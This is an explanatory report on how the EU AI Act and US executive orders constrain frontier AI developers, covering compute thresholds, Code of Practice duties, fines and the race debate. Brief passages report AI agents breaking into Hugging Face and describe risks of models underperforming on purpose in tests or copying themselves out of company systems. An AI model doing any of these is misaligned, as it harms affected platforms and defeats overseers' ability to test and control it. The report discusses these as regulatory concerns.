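# The EU AI Act and US Executive Orders as Constraints on Frontier AI Development, and Whether National Rules Can Shift an International Race

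## The rules, the developers they bind and the argument about a race

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Part of it applies to companies that train the most capable AI models and offer them in Europe, wherever the companies are based. The United States has no comparable federal statute. Its presidents have dealt with the same companies mostly through executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies, and through voluntary agreements. American and Chinese companies are competing to build better models, and much of the dispute about regulation is over whether rules that bind only some competitors make development safer or mostly help the others.

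### Where the developers are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Most are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. China has the next largest group, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The EU has Mistral AI, in Paris, and little else near the frontier. The EU therefore writes rules mainly for foreign companies, while the US writes them mainly for its own, and neither can send inspectors into developers' offices in China.

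A government still has more than one way to constrain a developer. The most direct is through location, since a company has to obey the authorities of the country where it operates. For example, the Congressional Research Service reports in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the US administration recently required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

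A government can also regulate developers that want customers in its territory, and the EU relies on this power. Most of the Act's duties for models begin when a developer places a model on the market, meaning it first makes the model available in the EU. A company in San Francisco that wants European customers therefore has to comply. The European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

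Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced processors, and Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the best ones. The United States restricts China's access to high-end chips, although it has licensed some sales, such as Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An export control like this can affect a developer that has no office or customers in the country imposing it. It limits how much computing the developer can do but has no direct bearing on how carefully the developer works.

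All of these forms of leverage weaken once a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A government can still fine the company, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### A regulation, an order and a promise

The legal instruments differ most in who can undo them and who has something to fear from breaking them.

| Instrument | Example | Who can change it | Who faces punishment |
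|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | EU AI Act | The European Parliament and the Council of member states, by passing an amending law | A developer that breaks it |
| Executive order | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | The president in office, alone; Congress can override it by statute | No private company, under the order itself |
| Voluntary commitment | White House accord (September 2026) | The companies that made it | Nobody |

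A regulation is slow to pass and slow to repeal, but it can be amended. In 2026 the EU adopted a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, that postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and, for systems inside regulated products, to August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The rules for general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, were not postponed. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces them, gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal questions that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the questions to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq)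 dates them to 29 August.

An executive order is quicker to issue and to revoke. President Biden signed Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months later. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the order in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector.

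Trump's Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the same basic form. It gives named officials 30 or 60 days to carry out tasks within existing law and budgets. It calls for officials to design a "voluntary framework" for developers, and a separate clause bars reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order as grounds to sue the government. An order can still lead to a penalty for a company, but only under a statute, such as export-control law, that already gives an agency power over the company.

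A company can choose how far to keep a voluntary commitment. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology companies signed a separate, voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September 2026, the day Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they met officials again on 3 December and agreed to deadlines of the end of the year for an internal team and an external auditor for model safety, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The companies also "will aim to have" a board committee review their compliance by then. A company that misses a date may lose face, but no regulator can fine it for breaking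 the accord.

The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it and that Meta did not. Musk's company, which Soares calls "X" but is probably xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to prove compliance another way.

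People also disagree about how voluntary the American framework is. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, collected two opposite complaints on the day of signing. Senator Bernie Sanders called Order 14409 "voluntary" and said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and expected officials to use such open-ended orders to gain control over developers. Both could be right about different companies. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. But a developer that has seen the government shut off a rival's model may not treat the next request as optional.

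### Race, lead, floor and leakage

Suppose two pizza shops compete on delivery time. Faster delivery wins customers, so each shop has a reason to let its riders run red lights, even if both owners would rather they didn't. The shops are in a race, a competition in which everyone gains by being first and so has a reason to spend less on safety. If one shop usually delivers ten minutes sooner than the other, its lead is ten minutes.

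The town council now requires every shop in town to fit speed limiters to its scooters. This requirement is a safety floor, the minimum safety effort the law allows from anyone subject to it. It stops the two shops from undercutting each other on safety, but changes nothing for an owner who had already fitted a stricter limiter. If a shop moves its kitchen just outside town and delivers as fast as before, that is leakage, the movement of a regulated activity to a place where the rule does not apply.

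The AI Act generally applies to developers that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based. It doesn't cover a developer outside the EU that serves only other markets, though a cyberattack by that developer's AI system could still reach the EU.

The US government's website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". This is a claim about the reward for being first. The claim that being first also tempts developers to be careless is separate, and one can accept either without the other. Analysts measure a lead in capability (how much better one model performs) or in months (how long the follower needs to catch up), and it may be between two companies or two countries.

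### What a rule might change

A rule can change how safely a developer builds a model, including which tests it runs, how it protects the model from theft and how it monitors people's use of the model. Much of the AI Act's regulation of the most capable models concerns such practices. Help Net Security reported that providers have to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, cyber offence and biological or chemical incidents.

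A rule can also change when a model comes out. Under Order 14409, developers can give the government access to a covered frontier model (one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold) for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Lennett noted that the draft Trump declined to sign in May allowed up to 90 days.

Finally, a rule can change how fast capability advances, but neither the Act nor Order 14409 limits that speed. Chip export controls are meant to slow development, but only abroad. A few politicians want to slow it at home. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", in a post that VOA quoted.

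A rule can delay every product by a month and leave the pace of research about the same. During a 30-day wait before release, the developer forgoes customers and revenue but keeps using the model internally, perhaps to help build the next one. Safety testing takes staff and computing time that could have gone into improving capability, so rules about how to build a model may slow progress a little. They might also prevent an accident that would have stopped work for much longer. The fear of losing a lead is a stronger argument against rules that slow capability than against a short delay before release, and it is weakest against a requirement that a developer would have met anyway.

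### The main positions

Supporters of binding rules argue first that they protect the public. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying when enforcement began that "the most advanced models create risks on an entirely new scale". She also said that the Act protects the public interest and gives companies legal certainty. Supporters also cite competition. Brussels has warned that fierce rivalry is pushing companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If so, a company that wants to test for longer loses ground to one that doesn't. A common minimum standard reduces that disadvantage, but only among the companies it covers and only if the regulator enforces it.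 Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that signed an open letter urging the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

The opposing view is that a country gives up its lead by regulating its own developers. On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an AI order hours before the ceremony. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to do anything that would get in the way (Fortune, 2026). Lennett described an overnight campaign against the draft by Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Twelve days later Trump signed a similar text with the shorter review window. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called it an important step, Fortune (2026) reported that day. The objection therefore did not extend to government review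 that developers could decline. Trump has been firmer about rules from outside the country, and at a summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

Others see national rules as a step towards an international agreement. Virkkunen is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that AI incidents often cross borders. In November, The Future Society and other groups sent EU leaders an open letter asking for full enforcement of the Act and for EU backing of an international Technology Stability Board that Canada had proposed. Uuk summarised both efforts. The groups also urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing use and test results, which any treaty would also need.

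The US government has taken up a narrower form of cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, and that he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two countries had announced the dialogue in September (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Sharing test methods does not require either side to slow down, which may be why both could agree to it.

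### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Order 14110.
- July 2025: The Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models.
- 2 August 2025: The Act's duties for those models begin to apply, a year before the Commission can fine anyone for breaking them.
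- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws that he regards as obstructing national policy.
- 21 May 2026: Trump postpones an order on the review of frontier models.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a voluntary review of up to 30 days.
- June 2026: The US government requires Anthropic to suspend access to two models.
- July 2026: AI agents running on OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
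- 2 August 2026: The AI Office gains the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models.
- 24 or 29 August 2026: The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information.
- Late September 2026: The United States and China announce a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.
- November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress, and the EU renews its push for a global AI pact.
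- November 2026: Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Shenzhen and agree, by Bessent's account, that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI.
- November 2026: The Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents.
- 2 December 2026: EU bans take effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content.
- 3 December 2026: US officials and the accord's signatories set dates for auditors and internal controls.

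## What the EU AI Act requires of frontier developers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with frontier developers mainly in Chapter V, which sets two levels of duty. Any company that provides a general-purpose AI model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model carries systemic risk, which in the Act means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, the company must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from attackers and report serious incidents.

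The Act states these duties in a few general sentences. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models and companies have to meet them. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. The Code of Practice describes practical steps developers can take to comply.

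### When a model is general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of things it can do, which is hard for a company to check. The Commission therefore normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training roughly measures a model's scale. The draft guidelines had suggested 10^22, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the threshold because its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider typical of what the Act should cover.

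The compute threshold is a proxy, and it does not apply where it would clearly misclassify a model. A model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it turns out to be good at a wide range of tasks. These exceptions don't affect frontier language models, which are far above the threshold.

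The Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which the model acquires its general abilities from a mass of data. It treats any changes the developer makes afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model. A developer that sells five successive versions from one pre-training run therefore has one model, and must keep assessing its risks for as long as it is in development or use.

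### The line at 10^25 FLOP

Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model enters the higher tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Elsewhere the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

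Because that is also hard to check, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros.

Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate which side of the line it is on:

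training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. The factor is 6 because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and the usual figure for its training data is 15.6 trillion tokens:

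6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which came out at the end of the same year, uses only about 37 billion of its parameters on any one token, and its training data came to about 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the threshold. The presumption therefore catches Meta's model and misses DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek-V3 was by most accounts at least as capable. The number measures how much computing a developer used, and a developer that gets more out of each operation can stay under it. (Both models are historical examples. The European Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for any model that was on the market before 2 August 2025.)

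The opposite problem is that too many models cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned about this in a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add tests of capability. The Commission has the power to do both, but the threshold in the Act's text was still 10^25 FLOP as of 27 July 2026.

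The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as models subject to the extra duties in July 2025. Those companies' 2026 flagship models are very likely above the threshold too. Outsiders can't confirm that with the formula unless the developer publishes both inputs, which makers of closed models seldom do.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as subject to the extra duties, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It uses criteria in an annex to the Act, such as benchmark results and number of users. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. An efficient developer therefore can't count on staying in the lower tier, but it gets some time there, while a developer with a bigger computing budget doesn't. That could favour companies that are short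 of chips and have learned to train models with fewer.

### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Developers book their computing well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures (for Llama 3.1 it would be 3.8 × 10^25) and explain how the provider calculated it.

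The Commission could therefore learn of a large training run before it starts, which few governments can do. The developer must notify the Commission but doesn't need its permission to train.

A provider that thinks its model doesn't belong in the higher tier can argue this in the notification. It bears the burden of proving that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, for instance with actual or forecast benchmark results. It can't rely on its safeguards to make this case, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model with strong protections still poses systemic risk, and that the protections are part of how the provider meets its duties.

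The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's case. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to refuse, it must first send the provider a draft of the decision and hear its reply. A provider whose model has been designated by the Commission can ask for a reassessment after six months. A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can still designate the model.

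A provider's chances should improve as better models appear, because its model is compared with the best ones at the time. A company whose model was trained with just over 10^25 FLOP has a much better argument today than it would have had in 2024.

### What every provider owes

Article 53 sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose models. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a page on an education-law site that copies the official text of July 2026, gives them in full. The provider must:

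- keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need about it;
- adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law, including for rights holders who have opted out of having their work used in training;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

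These duties mostly require providers to be open with customers, authors and officials. The AI Office can ask for the results of any safety test a provider has run, but the duties don't require the provider to run any particular test.

### What systemic risk adds

Article 55 sets out the safety duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that could come from the models' development, release or use, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and adequately secure the models and the hardware they run on against cyberattack.

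Nearly all the important terms in Article 55 are matters of judgement. It lists no tests and sets no level of danger above which a company may not release a model. Because it refers to the "state of the art", the required standard of safety can rise without any change in the law. The AI Office may later expect every developer to use a method that only the most careful one uses this year. Supporters can count this as an advantage in a fast-moving field, but it makes the cost of compliance hard for developers to predict. Reducing that uncertainty is a large part of the Code's purpose.

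### The Code's safety chapter

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright help developers comply with Article 53. Its third and last chapter, on safety and security, is by far the most demanding and helps them comply with Article 55.

A developer that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework, a standing document on how it will decide whether a model is safe enough. For each of the main risks, the developer defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It also describes the safeguards required at each tier and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

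The developer must then work through four risks for every model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or worse;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

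The developer also has to look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents or the concentration of power. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is and compares the result with its own criteria, leaving a safety margin in case, for example, tests underestimate the model. If the risk is unacceptable, it has to add safeguards, hold back or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again before going ahead.

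The developer sets the criteria and also decides whether the model meets them. But it must write and justify the criteria in advance and send them to the regulator, which makes them harder to change just before a launch. Finding out how much of this developers were already doing would require auditing their published documents.

The rules on testing are more concrete. Testers have to make a serious attempt to bring out everything the model can do, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it, and guard against the model underperforming on purpose. They should have enough time and adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases, which a developer rushing a release to match a rival's would have trouble fitting in.

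The developer must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process or the developer looked early and found nobody suitable. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. After release, it must give an adequate number of outside researchers free access, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

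The developer must submit all this to the AI Office in a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report gives detailed reasons why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It includes the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. The developer must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It may redact the report only where national security law requires it, which might matter to American developers whose models the US government has tested against a classified threshold.

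The safety chapter does not require the AI Office to approve the report before release. An office acting in good faith towards a developer can accept the full version up to 15 business days late, provided that it gets an interim one. The chapter is therefore closer to a duty to file accounts than to a drug approval, though the work it requires may still slow a release.

The developer must state which attackers its security measures defend against. The list must include at least insiders and an outside group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The minimum list does not name foreign intelligence services, but the developer must add any other attackers it expects. Insiders include AI models, so the measures also include isolating a model that might try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

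A developer doesn't have to follow the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. This exemption is sensible enough, since thieves gain little from stealing a model when a better one is free. But it makes part of Europe's minimum safety standards depend on open-weight releases elsewhere. If a Chinese company released an open-weight model better than a European developer's flagship, the European developer could drop those protections for the flagship and still comply with the Code.

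Incident reports have fixed deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
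| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

A developer must file a report once it reasonably suspects a link. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days after that. The preamble states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, presumably so that lawyers won't advise against it.

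### Who signed

The Commission announced 26 early signatories to the code of practice on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). A year later, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. Besides Mistral AI and the large American signatories, the list includes smaller companies that build nothing near the frontier.

xAI is there for the safety chapter only, which it told the public it would sign in July 2025, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. The company said it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. It has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

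Meta refused to sign any of the Code, even after the Commission had made clear that companies could opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Meta objected that the Code would hold back innovation and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The list of signatories includes no well-known Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

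Staying out of the Code changes only how a company proves that it complies with the Act. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Other companies have to offer "adequate alternative means" of compliance, and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. For example, Meta, which hasn't signed, still has to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it hasn't committed to the Code's five-day deadline for cyber breaches. The Commission could well judge Meta by that deadline anyway.

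The European Commission's *General FAQ* also acknowledged that signatories might need time to put some measures in place, such as the security commitment. A signature in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what a company was doing that year.

### Foreign companies and open weights

Foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. A Chinese developer that offers its model to Europeans, even free of charge, has the same duties as OpenAI, although the Commission may find it harder to collect a fine from a company with no European assets.

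A developer that supplies its model only to a firm outside the EU still counts as the model's provider if that firm builds the model into a product and sells the product in Europe. If the developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, the firm becomes the provider instead, as LexBlog explains. A developer can therefore avoid the Act by giving up European users, which is a form of leakage, but it then loses access to a large market.

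Developers of open-weight models get a partial exemption. They don't have to keep documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model if the licence lets anyone use, change and share it freely, and if they publish the parameters and information about the architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, they also must not make money from the model. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. Models with systemic risk get no exemption. On compute alone, the developer of a new model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have every duty, while the developer of one like DeepSeek-V3 could avoid the documentation.

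Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission estimates would cost tens of millions of euros. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so someone who does this to an open-weight model usually won't have a provider's duties, and the burden stays with the original developer. A developer that has signed the safety chapter must choose safeguards that suit how it releases the model and that resist such tampering, which may be hard once the parameters are public.

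### Research, national security and use inside the company

The Act doesn't cover models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It also exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so a developer that sells the same model to an army and to the public must still meet its duties for the public version.

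The research exclusion raises a harder question about internal use, when a developer runs a model inside the company before or without releasing it. A developer may use its most capable model for its own coding and research for months before any customer sees it. During that time the model could be stolen or break out of a test environment, just as it could after release. If the race is about who builds the next model first, much of it takes place during internal use.

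For a model that is later released in the EU, the law is fairly clear that the developer's obligations begin before release. The Commission counts the life of the model from the start of pre-training and expects continuous risk assessment throughout. Article 55 covers risks from development as well as from release and use. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter agree to continue developing or using a model only while its risks are acceptable, and "use" includes use by the developer itself. Their Model Report has to describe how they have used the model so far, including to build or oversee other models. A developer could still argue that it is not a "provider", and so owes nothing, until it places the model on the market, but it would have to explain why the Act requires a notification before training is complete.

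The Commission's guidelines treat a model as being on the market, even if it never goes on sale, when the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Freshfields lists this kind of internal use alongside more obvious examples, such as an app or a cloud service. An unreleased model that checks every answer from a public chatbot before the customer sees it would probably qualify.

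It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that only the company's own researchers use, to help build its successor. The more natural reading is that it doesn't, for as long as the model stays in the lab. One could argue that the Act does cover it, because the successor is a product for third parties and the internal model was essential to making it. But by that argument almost any useful research tool would count as being on the market, and little would be left of the exclusion for research. Settling the question would take a ruling by the Court of Justice, because the guidelines aren't binding.

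The AI Office may still learn about an internal model through the Model Report for a released one. That report must describe the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that the developer will use to improve the released model over the next six months. This gives officials some idea of the company's internal work, but no right to make the company test or secure the internal model.

### What the Omnibus changed

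The 2026 Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not change the core of these rules. The Commission's online version of the Act labels the passages that the Omnibus amended, and Article 51 has no such label. The consolidated text still contains the 10^25 threshold, the four duties in Article 53 and the four in Article 55.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment or in regulated products. This gives a frontier developer more time only if it also sells such a system. The new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content can affect frontier developers directly, since several of them offer image generators. Their chatbots must also identify themselves as machines under transparency rules that took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security. These measures have little bearing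 on whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

### Powers and fines

The Commission has been able to enforce Chapter V since that same day in August. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lays out its powers in rough order of severity:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a provider.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access through the provider's interface or to the source code.
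- Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply, to reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that broke the rules intentionally or negligently, refused access, ignored a measure or gave misleading information.

The AI Office has begun by sending questions to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It has help from a panel of 60 independent scientists and a whistleblower channel, according to Verdict. The chairs of the safety chapter had asked for such a channel a year earlier. The channel may be especially useful for monitoring how companies use their own models internally, which often only employees can see.

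For any large developer the ceiling on a fine is 3% of turnover, since the alternative limit of €15 million is the higher one only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The percentage applies to worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, which helps companies that are growing fast. Take a developer whose last annual accounts show a turnover of €10 billion and which is on course for €30 billion this year:

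0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million

That is the ceiling, and it comes to only 1% of the current year's sales.

A fine of 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days of sales, or fewer if the company is growing. A developer that expected to gain more than that by releasing a model early might decide to accept the fine, at least once. It would have more reason to fear losing access to the EU market under Article 93, because it would lose European revenue for as long as the restriction lasted, and rivals could sign up its customers in the meantime.

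## What US executive orders have asked of frontier developers since 2023

President Biden's Order 14110 is the only main US executive order on AI since 2023 that tried to impose requirements on frontier developers. President Trump's orders have removed those requirements, challenged state AI laws and invited developers to show the government their models before release. Most binding American safety rules for frontier developers now come from the states.

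| Order | What it asked of frontier developers | Power behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14110 (October 2023) | Reports on large training runs, security and safety tests | Defense Production Act | Trump rescinded it before the reporting rule was final |
| 14179 (January 2025) | Nothing | The president's authority over agencies | Led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025 |
| 14365 (December 2025) | Nothing; it targets state AI laws | Lawsuits and conditions on federal grants | The Justice Department sued over Colorado's law |
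| 14409 (June 2026) | Early government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, if the developer agrees | None over developers | Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it |
| 14434 (September 2026) | Nothing; it changes the government's terminology | The president's authority over agencies | In force |

### Order 14110: reports above 10^26 FLOP

Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building, or intending to build, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model capable enough to threaten national security or public safety. Until Commerce set technical criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

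A company had to tell the government about its current and planned training runs, who held the model's parameters, how it protected both from attackers, and how the model had performed in adversarial tests. Those tests covered, for example, whether the model made it easier to develop biological weapons or to exploit software flaws. Companies also had to report the location and power of any very large computing cluster they acquired, meaning one with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 FLOP per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size could train a model up to the reporting threshold in less than two weeks:

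10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs get perhaps 40% of the theoretical maximum, so it would take about a month.

Biden's order didn't require companies to run any particular test, and officials couldn't use the reports to block a release. At first it would have covered very few models. Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, fell well short of the threshold, and probably no model had passed it when Biden signed the order. The reports would have mattered more for later generations of models, because the government would have learned what developers were training before the public did.

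Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether industry can meet national defence needs. Wilful refusal is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics thought it a stretch to apply the statute to safety tests of commercial software, but no court ruled on the question.

The duty took effect only in part. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the statute to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, including on their safety tests. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports from any company that was training a model above the threshold or planned to start within six months. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, so developers never had to report on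 a regular schedule. The statute has not changed in response, and a later president could try to use it the same way.

### Order 14179, the Action Plan and CAISI

Three days after rescinding Biden's order, Trump signed Order 14179, which placed no duty on developers. It set a US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and required officials to suspend, revise or rescind anything agencies had done under the old order that conflicted with that policy. It also called for an action plan within 180 days.

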